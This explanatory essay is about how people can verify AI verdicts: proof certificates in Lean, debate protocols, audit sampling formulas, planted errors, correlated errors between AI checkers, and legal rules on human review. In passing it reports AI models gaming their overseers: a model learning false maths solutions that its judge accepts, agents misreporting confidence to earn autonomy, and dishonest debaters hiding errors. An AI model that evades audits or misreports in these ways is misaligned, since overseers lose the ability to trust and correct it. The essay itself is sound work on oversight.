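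### Why "there is no flaw" is harder to check

When an AI finds a conflict in an event schedule, it can name the two sessions, and the organiser only has to compare their times. Checking a report of no conflicts takes more work, because the report covers every pair of sessions and a single missed conflict would make it wrong.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a maze. If an AI reports that there is a way through, it can draw the route, and a person can check it by tracing it with a finger. If the route runs into a wall, she learns only that this route fails, since another may exist. If the AI reports that there is no way through, it has no route for her to check.

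Some negative findings are still easy to check. Some concern a list that is complete and short enough to go through, such as the 100 requirements. In others, the absence of one thing follows from the presence of another. For example, a maze drawn on paper has no way through if an unbroken line of wall separates the entrance from the exit, so the AI can highlight that wall as its certificate. Freivalds' test also checks a negative finding, that none of the product's million entries is wrong.

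If an agent reports "no sign of fraud", an auditor could ask it to break the verdict into narrower claims, such as "no two suppliers share a bank account". She can sort the suppliers by account number in ordinary software, which puts any duplicates next to each other, and look down the column in a minute or two. She still has to make sure that the list includes every supplier. These checks can't confirm the broad verdict, because nobody has a complete list of the ways to commit fraud.

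### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians routinely prove that something doesn't exist among infinitely many possibilities. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. A proof can confirm this even though no search could cover every case.

Checking a long proof by reading it is slow and unreliable. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Several mathematicians had been checking it intensively for two months when a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles spent about a year repairing the gap, with help from his former student Richard Taylor. The published version was 129 pages long.

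In August 2026, agents based on Anthropic's Claude finished a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which every logical step must be explicit so that a computer can check it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, including proofs of the 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses. In October, the company Axiom released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. Agents directed by Axiom's staff wrote this proof too. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the Lean version took 24 days and has about 43.1 million lines.

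The classification of finite simple groups is also a negative finding, because it establishes that no such group is missing from the list. While working through the published literature for *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in the argument for one of the major steps, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and their proof takes a different route around it. Writing the certificate was therefore a kind of reinvestigation.

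Lean has a small central program, called the kernel, that checks every step, so nobody has to read the 13 million lines to trust the result. People relying on the proof still have to check some things themselves, but much less than the full proof.

Most importantly, they have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Suppose somebody typing Fermat's theorem accidentally required n to be both greater than 2 and less than 2. No number meets both conditions, so the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. For the real proof, Anthropic used a program to confirm that the statement matched the one already in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. The classification needs more care because its statement relies on definitions of whole families of groups. If one definition were so broad that it covered every group, the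 theorem would be true but would not classify anything.

Reviewers also have to check what the proof assumes. Lean lets people mark a step with a placeholder instead of proving it, and add assumptions of their own. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof contains no placeholders and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

A bug in proof-checking software can make it accept a false proof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security firm got Lean to display blue check marks next to a few lines of nonsense, written as a joke in September 2026. The firm used a bug in how Lean cuts up text. When asked for one character from an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition returned nothing, while its compiled code returned the whole text. Together, the two results implied that an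 empty text was the same as a non-empty one, and anything can be proved from a contradiction.

The proof relied on an extra assumption, that the compiled code was correct, so the kernel was not at fault. Anyone who asked Lean to print the proof's assumptions would have seen four instead of three. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. The kernel has also had an error of its own, so Trail of Bits recommends more work on separately written kernels that can check the same proof. Checking a proof with a second kernel is another form of independent second reading, and it takes people little work because computers do it.

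In practice, people may neglect even these short checks. About 45% of the papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, explains which tests AI-written code needs before anyone relies on it. As of mid-November, nobody had run these tests systematically on OpenAI's papers. Three of the papers, none of which had Lean code, have been retracted because of a sign error.

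A certificate like this moves nearly all of the work from the reviewer to the AI system, but it doesn't reduce the total. The agents produced about six billion tokens (words or parts of words) to write the Fermat proof, even though they were following a known proof. A competent mathematician can do the work that remains for the reviewer.

### Do explanations make checking easier?

Most everyday verdicts come with an explanation rather than a proof, and people given explanations have often accepted the AI's wrong answers, as in the experiments with ChatGPT's fact-checks. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the answer. In their view, it doesn't matter much whether the explanation is simple or accurately describes how the AI reached its conclusion.

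They tested this idea against earlier experiments covering 29 combinations of task and explanation. They asked whether a person with an AI's explanation did better than both the person alone and the AI alone. In 24 combinations, the explanation mostly described the AI's decision process, for example by highlighting the words that had influenced it. None of these showed a clear benefit from the explanation. In three of them, the person and the AI together beat either alone, but they also did so without the explanation. In the other five combinations, the explanation let people check the answer, for instance by tracing a path through a maze, and all five showed a benefit.

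When people can check the answers, even a very poor AI can help. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 categories. One is right 80% of the time, the other is right 50% of the time, and the AI is right only 10% of the time. If both people can always tell when the AI is right, they can accept its answer in those cases and work out the rest themselves, which raises their accuracy to 82% and 55%.

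Explanations that describe the AI's reasoning are much harder to use. A reviewer may miss a wrong answer because the AI gave a sensible reason for it, or reject a right answer because the reason was bad. Some of the London arbiters seem to have made the second mistake when they saw boxes drawn around healthy tissue in women who had cancer. A reviewer who avoids both mistakes still has to solve the problem herself, so the explanation saves her no time.

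Fok and Weld argue convincingly that an explanation can help someone check a single decision even if it doesn't reflect how the AI actually reached its answer. The factors 83 and 97 are equally good evidence whether the AI calculated them or remembered them from a table. Some object that explanations should be faithful to the AI's process, and Fok and Weld agree that faithfulness can help people learn over time what an AI is good at, or help engineers find faults in it.

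The more serious objection is that the theory may be partly circular. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, in experiments whose results were already public. They also treat verification as a matter of degree, so a drawing that shows 90% of the path through a maze would still count as useful. This is realistic, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, because almost any explanation that helps could count as having made checking easier. The tasks also differed in other ways. A maze has a definite answer, but no explanation can tell someone for certain whether a particular prisoner will reoffend.

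A fairer test would rate the explanations before anyone saw the results. Fok and Weld make one prediction of this kind, about a maze with three exits where the question is which exit is nearest. They expect that drawing the shortest route to the AI's chosen exit won't help people much, but that drawing the shortest routes to all three will. Even three routes wouldn't be a certificate, because a person would still have to trust that no shorter ones exist.

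### Checking a single step of a debate

A reviewer who can't find the weak point in a long argument may still be able to judge that point once somebody shows it to her. The theory of debate builds on this. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which one AI does the whole task and writes down every step, and a second AI looks for a mistake. If the second objects to a step, the human judge checks only that step.

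One of their examples is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The first AI, Alice, collects the studies and decides which to exclude. For each exclusion, she estimates the share of people who would agree that the study has a clear flaw. Suppose she says 75% for one study and the second AI, Bob, objects. Human raters then look at only that study. If close to 75% of them see the flaw, Alice wins the debate. Otherwise, Bob wins.

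If Alice's final answer is wrong, some step in her argument must be wrong, and Bob can win by naming it. If every step is right, any objection he makes will fail when the judge checks it. The judge can therefore check only the step Bob disputes, if any, and rely on his incentive to find flaws instead of searching a long argument herself.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out how little the judge has to read. They break a calculation into steps, each of which combines two yes-or-no values into a third. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob names one that he says doesn't follow from its inputs. If there are about a million steps, the judge needs 20 bits (yes-or-no answers) to identify the one Bob has named. She needs three more to read its result and its two inputs, for a total of 23. Doubling the length of the calculation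 adds only one bit.

Alice and Bob still have to do all the work. The theorems assume that the honest side always has a winning move and always finds it, but in the experiments with human debaters, the honest side sometimes overlooked the evidence that would have won. The 2023 paper also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and that a person could in principle check the whole argument by reading all of it.

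When human judgements vary, small disagreements at each step can add up over a long task. The 2023 guarantee therefore applies only when the final result isn't too sensitive to them. The number of human judgements needed doesn't grow with the length of the task, but it can be large. Even if the result is no more sensitive than the individual judgements are, the constants in the published protocol require roughly 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Those constants were presumably chosen to keep the proof simple, and a practical version would need far fewer ratings, but the theorem alone doesn't show that such a debate would take little human work.

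A dishonest debater may also be able to write an argument so tangled that no opponent could find the error in a reasonable time, even knowing there is one. Researchers call this the obfuscated argument problem. The 2023 protocol avoids it by requiring an argument that people could check step by step, so it doesn't cover conclusions that have no such argument.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) question whether anyone can count on having two equally capable AIs, one of which tells the truth, and ask what a reviewer can do with only one. Earlier researchers had proved that no method works for every task that depends on human judgement. If the conclusion changes whenever a single judgement is wrong, the reviewer may have to check them all. But if the conclusion would stay the same even with a small share of wrong judgements, she can check a random sample. The AI first has to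 commit to its record of questions and answers, so that it can't alter the record after she picks the sample.

Suppose an AI has made 1,000 judgements about studies of caffeine, and its conclusion would stand even if 5% of them were wrong. If the conclusion is wrong because of wrong judgements, there must be more than 50 of them, and a random sample of 59 judgements has at least a 95% chance of including at least one. A person could check 59 judgements in a day or two. The verdict "no sign of fraud" has no such margin for error, because two pages out of 400 are enough to overturn it.

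## Which cases should be reinvestigated in full, and how many?

Most verdicts come without a certificate, so someone has to decide which cases to reinvestigate. A full reinvestigation is worthwhile when the harm it would prevent outweighs the extra work. The best candidates are cases where the AI is likely to be wrong or where a mistake would be very harmful. Reinvestigating a few hundred of the remaining cases, chosen at random, gives an estimate of how often the AI is wrong in them. A second AI can redo some of the work with little extra effort, but it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

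### How much a second check adds

In the earlier example, two readers who each missed 20% of problems both missed anywhere from 4% to 20% of them, depending on how closely the second followed the first. A general formula gives the figure for any pair. Call the two miss rates m₁ and m₂. Let r be the correlation between the readers' errors, which is 0 if one reader's misses say nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same problems. The share of problems that both miss is:

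m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared errors. If each reader misses 20% of problems and r is 0.5, both miss the same 12% of problems (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16). The second reader then catches only 8 of every 20 problems that the first missed.

Nobody knows r in advance. A programme can estimate it from cases where the truth eventually came out, by counting how many of the first reader's misses the second reader also missed.

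### When redoing one case pays

Suppose an AI gives the wrong verdict in 5% of cases. People who read its report catch 30% of those errors, people who redo the investigation catch 70%, and redoing costs $200 more per case than reading. In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 50 errors, of which reading catches 15 and redoing catches 35. Redoing all 1,000 cases therefore costs an extra $200,000 and catches 20 more errors, or $10,000 per extra error caught. This is worthwhile if the average error costs more than $10,000.

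In symbols, p is the chance that the AI is wrong, c₁ and c₂ are the catch rates of reading and redoing, k is the extra cost of a redo, and L is the loss from an error that gets through. The redo pays when:

p(c₂ − c₁)L > k

The answer depends heavily on numbers that few organisations have measured. If the AI errs in 1% of cases instead of 5%, the break-even point rises from $10,000 to $50,000. If reading catches 60% of errors instead of 30%, it rises from $10,000 to $40,000. The catch rates must also be specific to the AI's own errors. For example, the second reader above finds 80% of problems overall, but her catch rate for the AI's errors, c₂, is only 40%.

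So far this ignores false overrules. Let f₁ and f₂ be the shares of right verdicts that readers and redoers reject, and let F be the cost of each such mistake. The condition becomes:

p(c₂ − c₁)L > k + (1 − p)(f₂ − f₁)F

If readers reject 1% of correct verdicts and people who redo the investigation reject 3%, redoing 1,000 cases adds 19 false overrules. At $2,000 each, these raise the break-even cost of a missed error from $10,000 to $11,900. Redoing also prevents 20 missed errors, so if a false overrule costs as much as a missed error, redoing pays only when each mistake costs more than $200,000.

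Redoing the investigation can also reduce the number of correct verdicts that are overruled, because someone who goes back to the evidence may resolve a doubt that would lead a reader to reject the verdict. If readers reject 4% of correct verdicts and people who redo the investigation reject 1%, the break-even point in the $2,000 example falls to $7,150.

### How many cases to redo at random

An auditing firm that has never measured its agent's error rate can't use either formula until it estimates that rate from a random sample. Suppose the agent gives 10,000 verdicts a year and 2% of them are wrong. If the firm redoes 150 at random and makes no mistakes itself, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error, because the chance that all 150 verdicts are right is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. If a redo has only a 70% chance of catching an error, the firm's chance of finding at least one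 falls to about 88%, and it needs 213 redos to get back to 95%.

A clean sample limits how many mistakes the agent is likely to make, though it doesn't prove that it makes none. After n redos with no errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n, because a rate of 3/n would produce a clean sample only about 5% of the time. For 150 clean redos, the limit is 2%. If each redo catches 70% of errors, the firm has to divide that limit by 0.7, which gives 2.9%.

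If an error costs $20,000 and the other figures are as before, redoing every case saves money only if the agent errs in more than 2.5% of cases. To be 95% confident that the error rate is lower than that, the firm needs 172 redos that find no errors. If one redo finds an error, the firm needs about 270 in total. Either sample would cost far less than redoing all 10,000 cases.

Auditors who forget that their own checks are imperfect can underestimate how many errors were missed, as happened at laboratories that examine cervical smears for signs of cancer. Most American laboratories estimated what share of abnormal smears they caught by re-examining some of those they had called normal. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, report that this usually gave a figure well above 95%, while large blinded studies found about 80%. The laboratories'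 estimates were too high because the second look caught only about 30% of the mildest abnormalities that the first had missed. If a laboratory seems to miss 5% but its audit catches only 30% of misses, the real figure is closer to 17%.

The 3/n rule also assumes that each redo is an independent test. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, found no false claims among 178 made by an AI code reviewer, which would suggest an error rate below about 2%. But the claims all came from repeated runs on the same eight pieces of code, so Kwon declined to use the figure as an upper limit. An auditing firm that redid 150 files from three clients would have the same problem. The sample would also be weak evidence about next year's verdicts if the firm switched to a new model.

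Random samples are worst at finding errors that are rare but serious. Suppose 3 of the 10,000 verdicts are wrong and would each cost the firm $5 million. The expected loss is then $1,500 per verdict, and redoing every case would pay, because catching an extra 40% of errors is worth $600 a case. But a random sample of 150 has about a 4% chance of including any of the three. For a 95% chance, the firm would have to redo about 6,300 randomly chosen files. It would do better to identify beforehand the files that could lead to a $5 million loss and redo all of those.

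### Choosing cases by risk, confidence or disagreement

Random selection also corrects very little. If 200 of 10,000 verdicts are wrong, a random sample of 150 contains three of them on average and leaves 197 uncorrected. Suppose 500 files share a warning sign, and 100 of the wrong verdicts are among them. If the firm redoes 150 of those files, it will find about 30 errors instead of three.

Redoing only the marked files will reveal nothing about the other 100 errors, which are in files that looked safe. One option is to redo 100 marked files and 50 of the rest, then weight each result by the size of the group it came from. Suppose 20 of the 100 marked files are wrong and none of the other 50 are. The marked group then accounts for about 100 errors among the 10,000 files, and a sample of 50 with no errors can't rule out many more in the rest, so the agent's error rate can't be calculated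 as 20 out of 150.

American rules for cervical smears combine the two methods. *Laboratory Requirements* obliges laboratories to recheck at least 10% of the cases that screeners called negative, choosing them at random and including some from high-risk patients. When a patient is found to have cancer or a serious precancerous change, the laboratory must also re-examine any normal smears it still has from her previous five years. An auditing firm could similarly re-examine a client's old files when a fraud comes to light.

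*Comparison of the performance of rapid prescreening, 10% random review* (Tavares, Alves de Sousa and colleagues, 2008) compared three ways of finding missed abnormalities among 6,135 smears at a clinic.

| Method | Missed cases found | Time, relative to the random review |
|---|---|---|
| Second look at a random 10% of negative smears | 7 | 1 |
| Second look at negative smears from high-risk patients | 32 | 2 |
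| Quick look at every smear before the full examination | 132 | 2 |

Risk-based selection found more than twice as many cases per hour as random selection. The quick look did far better than either. It raised the share of abnormal smears that the clinic caught from 71% to 92%, though about a third of the abnormalities it flagged weren't real.

This is a good reason to doubt that fully redoing a few cases is always the best use of a reviewer's time. The quick look re-examined the evidence itself, and it covered everyone. It worked because a trained person can spot abnormal cells in about a minute. Nobody can find two matching account numbers in 400 pages of invoices that quickly, although software that compares the account numbers in every file would be a reasonable equivalent. Utagawa, Shirata and colleagues (2008), in *Performance of 3 Methods for Quality Control for Gynecologic Cytology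 Diagnoses*, also preferred a quick look at every negative smear, but saw some value in the 10% review for judging how far to trust new staff.

An AI's stated confidence is another way to choose cases. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking experiment, the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident made up 15% of the total but contained about 47% of its errors. Selecting by confidence is therefore useful, but it would miss the other half of the errors, which were in sentences where the AI was more confident.

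It may also stop working once the AI's confidence affects whether anyone checks its verdict. Kwon cites a theorem by Lovén and colleagues that a system can lose its incentive to report its confidence honestly if greater confidence earns it more autonomy. Selecting cases by how much is at stake is harder to game, as long as the agent doesn't supply that estimate.

Reviewers can also ask several AIs and redo the cases on which they disagree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority was wrong on 280 of 1,000 items. The models had disagreed on about 251 of those 280, so a reviewer who redid every disputed item would have redone 90% of the errors, but she would have had to redo 681 items, about two-thirds of the total. On the 319 items where all nine agreed,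 they were wrong 9% of the time. The sentences came from a collection that people also find hard to agree on, so models would probably disagree less often on ordinary work.

### Testing the reviewers with planted errors

All these calculations depend on the reviewer's catch rate, and planting errors is a direct way to measure it. The firm takes an old file in which investigators proved fraud, attaches a false report of "no sign of fraud", and adds it to the auditor's pile without telling her. If she catches 14 out of 20 planted errors, her catch rate is about 70%. If she also found seven real errors in the same period, she probably missed about three others. With only 20 planted errors, her true rate could be anywhere from 46% to 88%, so the total number of real errors could be from about 8 to 15.

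Airports routinely use software that adds images of guns, knives or bombs to X-rays of real luggage and tells screeners straight afterwards if they have found one. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) note in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that many countries require this and that airports also use it to identify weak screeners. At least two laboratories in Wales mixed known positive slides into those that staff were checking, according to *Technological advances*, a review of the country's cervical screening programme.

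People miss more targets as targets become rarer, which suggests that reviewers will get worse at catching an AI's errors as the AI improves. Planting also helps with this problem. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes. The T appeared in 10% of the ordinary images. The researchers added 50 images with feedback, and the T appeared in half of these for one group of students and in all of them for the other. When these images were included, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images and raised almost no more false alarms.

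The benefit was narrow, however. In a second experiment, the students looked for both a T and an O, and their improvement at finding each depended on how often it had appeared among the planted images. Eye tracking also showed that the planted images drew people's eyes towards similar shapes but didn't make them inspect more of the image. Auditors who practise on duplicate invoices may therefore become better at noticing duplicate invoices but no better at noticing a shared bank account.

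The catch rate has the same limitation. It applies only to errors like the planted ones, and nobody can plant a kind of error they haven't thought of. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that some of the airport images look artificial, which could make them less effective. A firm that plants errors also has to remove them all before a client or patient receives a false verdict.

Planted errors can also test an AI reviewer. Kwon mixed 12 invented claims into those that a scoring system was judging, and the system rejected all 12. By the 3/n rule, a system with that record could still miss up to a quarter of such claims.

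### Does the threat of an audit make an agent more honest?

An audit can prevent errors even in cases that nobody redoes, if whoever prepares the verdicts knows that a false one might lead to a penalty. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), the economist Robert Townsend studied agreements in which one side knows how much money came in and the other has to pay to find out. In the best-known application, a lender accepts a fixed repayment without an inspection, and pays for one only when the borrower reports that he can't afford the repayment, because a dishonest borrower could save money by making that report.

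For the auditor, that report is "no sign of fraud", the easiest verdict to give without reading the file. An agent that reports fraud has to point to some evidence anyway. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) analyses a more general version in which the chance of an audit depends on what the agent reports.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents. Suppose an agent gains G if the auditor accepts a false report and loses P if she detects it. Leaving aside the effort that each kind of report takes, lying doesn't pay if the chance of detection is at least:

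G/(G + P)

If the penalty for a false report is nine times the gain from it, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter it. An auditor who catches 70% of false reports when she redoes the work must then redo about one case in seven. If honest work takes more effort than faking it, the effort saved counts as part of the gain, so she needs to redo more cases.

A larger penalty would let the auditor check fewer cases, but it would also fall on any honest agent whose correct verdict she rejected by mistake. An auditor who often makes this mistake therefore can't rely on large penalties.

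The agent must not be able to tell which cases the reviewer will check. *Interpretive Guidelines §493.1274*, the official guidance on the American smear rule, tells laboratories to keep screeners from knowing which slides will be rechecked. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes a scheduler that spends a fixed audit budget where it should detect the most per dollar, but also randomises the choice. The paper argues that a predictable audit is no better than none against an agent that is gaming the system.

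Unlike a borrower, a trained model has no money to lose. A penalty can affect it during training, when the developer adjusts the model to earn more reward, but if a client catches a false verdict a year later, the model doesn't change unless the developer uses that result in further training. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* tries to solve this problem by stating the agent's pay and authority in its instructions, which works only if the model behaves as though it cares about them.

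Training also rewards whatever gets past the audit. A borrower already knows that he is lying, and the threat of inspection gives him a reason to stop. A model in training may instead discover a kind of false report that the auditor doesn't detect, as when a Google model learned to write wrong maths solutions that its judge accepted. Rare audits with large penalties are efficient against someone who can work out the odds, but training may include too few of them to teach the model anything.

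Deterrence works only on an agent that could have done better. If the agent overlooked the shared bank account, no penalty would have made it report the account. Deterrence is better suited to the company that sells the agent, because a company can lose money and can decide to spend more on testing.

### Can a second AI do the redo?

Many programmers already have AI review code that AI wrote. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 248,641 code changes on GitHub that an AI had written and an AI had reviewed. In 84% of them, at least one review came from the product that had written the code. People may also have reviewed many of these changes, but the AI reviewer was often the one most likely to miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code.

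A model from a different company may not be much more independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater for models from the same company, but also for more accurate models, even from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed legal questions chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

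More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, because good models would all disagree with a wrong key.

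Pairs of one leading model and one small open model had an error correlation of only 0.07. This may favor the small model as a checker, but the small models in the study were wrong 34% of the time on average. Using that error rate, the formula at the start of this section roughly estimates how each checker would do on 1,000 verdicts from a leading model that is wrong 8% of the time.

| Second checker | Wrong verdicts it disputes | Right verdicts it disputes |
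|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 32 of 80 | 32 of 920 |
| A small open model | 44 of 80 | 304 of 920 |

The small model exposes 12 more errors, but somebody has to settle 348 disputes instead of 64. A more independent checker is useful only if it is also good at the task.

Adding more models helps less when their errors are correlated. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, they provide about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Kohli's nine models had a correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models would be worth more than 2.6. The best single model did about as well as the panel on one set of sentences and better on two others. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges to check product descriptions. That panel was worth about 2.6 independent judges, but it still did better than any single judge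 in it.

In these experiments, models mostly judged short answers, which is closer to a review than to redoing a long investigation. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested full redos by repeating a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program, this time using AI agents instead of people. Forty-eight of the agents' programs passed an initial test, and the researchers then ran each one on a million random inputs.

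Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the faulty programs contained the same mistake. Where they needed the smallest circle that encloses three points, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. This mistake appeared in programs written by agents from different companies and in all three programming languages.

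Even so, redoing the work helped. When three programs voted on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. More than half of the individual programs' failures came from one bad program, and outvoting it accounts for much of the improvement. Voting is good at removing mistakes that only one agent makes, but it can't remove a mistake that two out of three share.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and 12 mostly older models. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and only 27% when one model wrote all three. Asking for unconventional solutions made almost no difference. The programs' failures overlapped most on the unusual inputs that ordinary tests are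 most likely to leave out, such as the largest number a problem allowed.

The overlap may be larger still when the evidence doesn't settle the question. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three companies forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, though that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

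A second AI can still be good value because it is so cheap. Suppose the AI that errs in 5% of cases is joined by a second with the same error rate, which redoes each case for $2, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. The two would disagree in about 4% of cases, and a person could work through each of those for $200, bringing the total cost to about $10 per case. If she settled every dispute correctly, she would catch 21 of the 50 errors in 1,000 cases, compared with 15 for a person who only reads the reports and 35 for one who redoes everything. Each additional error caught would cost less than $2,000, so this arrangement is worthwhile at much lower stakes than a full human redo.

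The two AIs would agree on the other 29 errors, so nobody would look at them. The firm therefore needs to reserve some of its random human redos for cases where the AIs agree. Those redos also show how often the two systems are wrong together on the firm's own files, which is a better guide than a correlation others measured on multiple-choice questions.

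## What does the law require of a person who reviews an automated decision?

An auditing firm can decide how many files to redo by comparing costs, but it has less freedom when an automated verdict could deny someone a loan or a job. In Britain and the European Union, that person often has a legal right to have a human consider the decision. The reviewer must be competent and free to change the result, and must do more than routinely approve it. Lawmakers have been much less clear about whether the reviewer must go back to the underlying evidence. The EU's strictest rule on checking a machine's verdict requires two people to verify certain facial recognition matches, but it doesn't apply until December 2027.

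### How appeal courts divide the work

Judges have long had to decide how much of another judge's work to redo. In England, the rules for civil cases normally limit an appeal to "a review of the decision of the lower court". The appeal judges hold a rehearing only if a special rule provides for one or if a rehearing would be in the interests of justice. They don't usually hear witnesses or accept new evidence.

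In American federal courts, appeal judges decide questions of law, such as what a statute means, without giving any weight to the trial judge's answer. They accept the trial judge's findings of fact unless these are "clearly erroneous", even if they would have decided differently.

*Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985) began when Phyllis Anderson applied to run a city's recreation programme and the city hired a man. The trial judge heard the witnesses and found that the city had discriminated against her. An appeal court read the record and disagreed, but the US Supreme Court restored the judge's finding because it was a plausible reading of the evidence.

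The Supreme Court gave several reasons for this deference. A trial judge hears a witness's tone of voice and sees her behavior, which a transcript doesn't record. Trial judges also have more practice at deciding facts, and the two sides have already concentrated on persuading the trial judge. Repeating the work would take a great deal of effort and add little accuracy. In a 2014 case about yoghurt, the English judge Kim Lewison wrote that an appeal court "will only be island hopping" in the sea of evidence that a trial judge considers as a whole.

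These reasons don't apply to questions of law. Several appeal judges with time to study a statute are at least as likely to read it correctly as one judge in the middle of a trial, and an uncorrected mistake could affect many later cases.

Some of the reasons for deferring to the first decision-maker do not apply when it is a machine. A lending system never meets the applicant. A bank employee can read the same application and also telephone him, so she can often judge the facts better. The applicant has usually had no chance to argue his case, whereas a trial judge rules only after both sides have presented evidence and challenged each other's.

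Lewison's point is harder to dismiss, because an auditor who reads ten extracts from a 400-page file sees only part of the evidence, while the agent may have read every page. But the agent may also have skipped pages, so the auditor can't assume it considered the whole file in the way that appeal judges can assume a trial judge considered the whole case. The agent's experience is a reason to defer to it only if tests on similar cases have shown that it is more accurate than the reviewer. The argument about cost still applies, though a second review may improve accuracy more when nobody has questioned the evidence before.

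The case for considering the law afresh is still strong. From 2016 to 2019, an Australian scheme called Robodebt automatically sent people demands to repay welfare benefits. It often assumed that they had earned their income evenly across the year, so someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could appear to have been earning while she claimed. An employee who redid the calculation would have got the same debt. The error was in the assumption, which had no proper legal basis, and one fresh look at whether it was lawful would have helped everyone affected.

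### What Article 22 of the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. An organisation can make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

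The law provides for a human reviewer at two times. If she takes a real part in the decision before it takes effect, it isn't solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. Otherwise, she may have to review it later if the affected person asks.

European data protection authorities said in 2017 that a reviewer's involvement in a decision must be more than a token gesture. They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. "All the relevant data" could mean only the data the machine used, or everything that bears on the case. The Dutch authority favoured the broader meaning in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, it requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use.

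The choice matters if, for example, a taxi app suspends a driver for taking a long detour. His recorded route will confirm the detour, but the reviewer has to ask him or check a source outside the app to learn that the police had closed the direct road.

The Dutch authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000 over decisions of this kind. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case, reports that Uber suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings, without any human intervention. Uber said it had never automated permanent removals and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, according to a report carried by Euronext. Because the Dutch authority found that no human had been involved, the case doesn't settle how much a reviewer would have had to do.

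Courts can also disregard a human reviewer who adds nothing to the decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply to a credit agency even when a bank employee signs the refusal.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, when provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Organisations can now make significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, though tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. Under the new test, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

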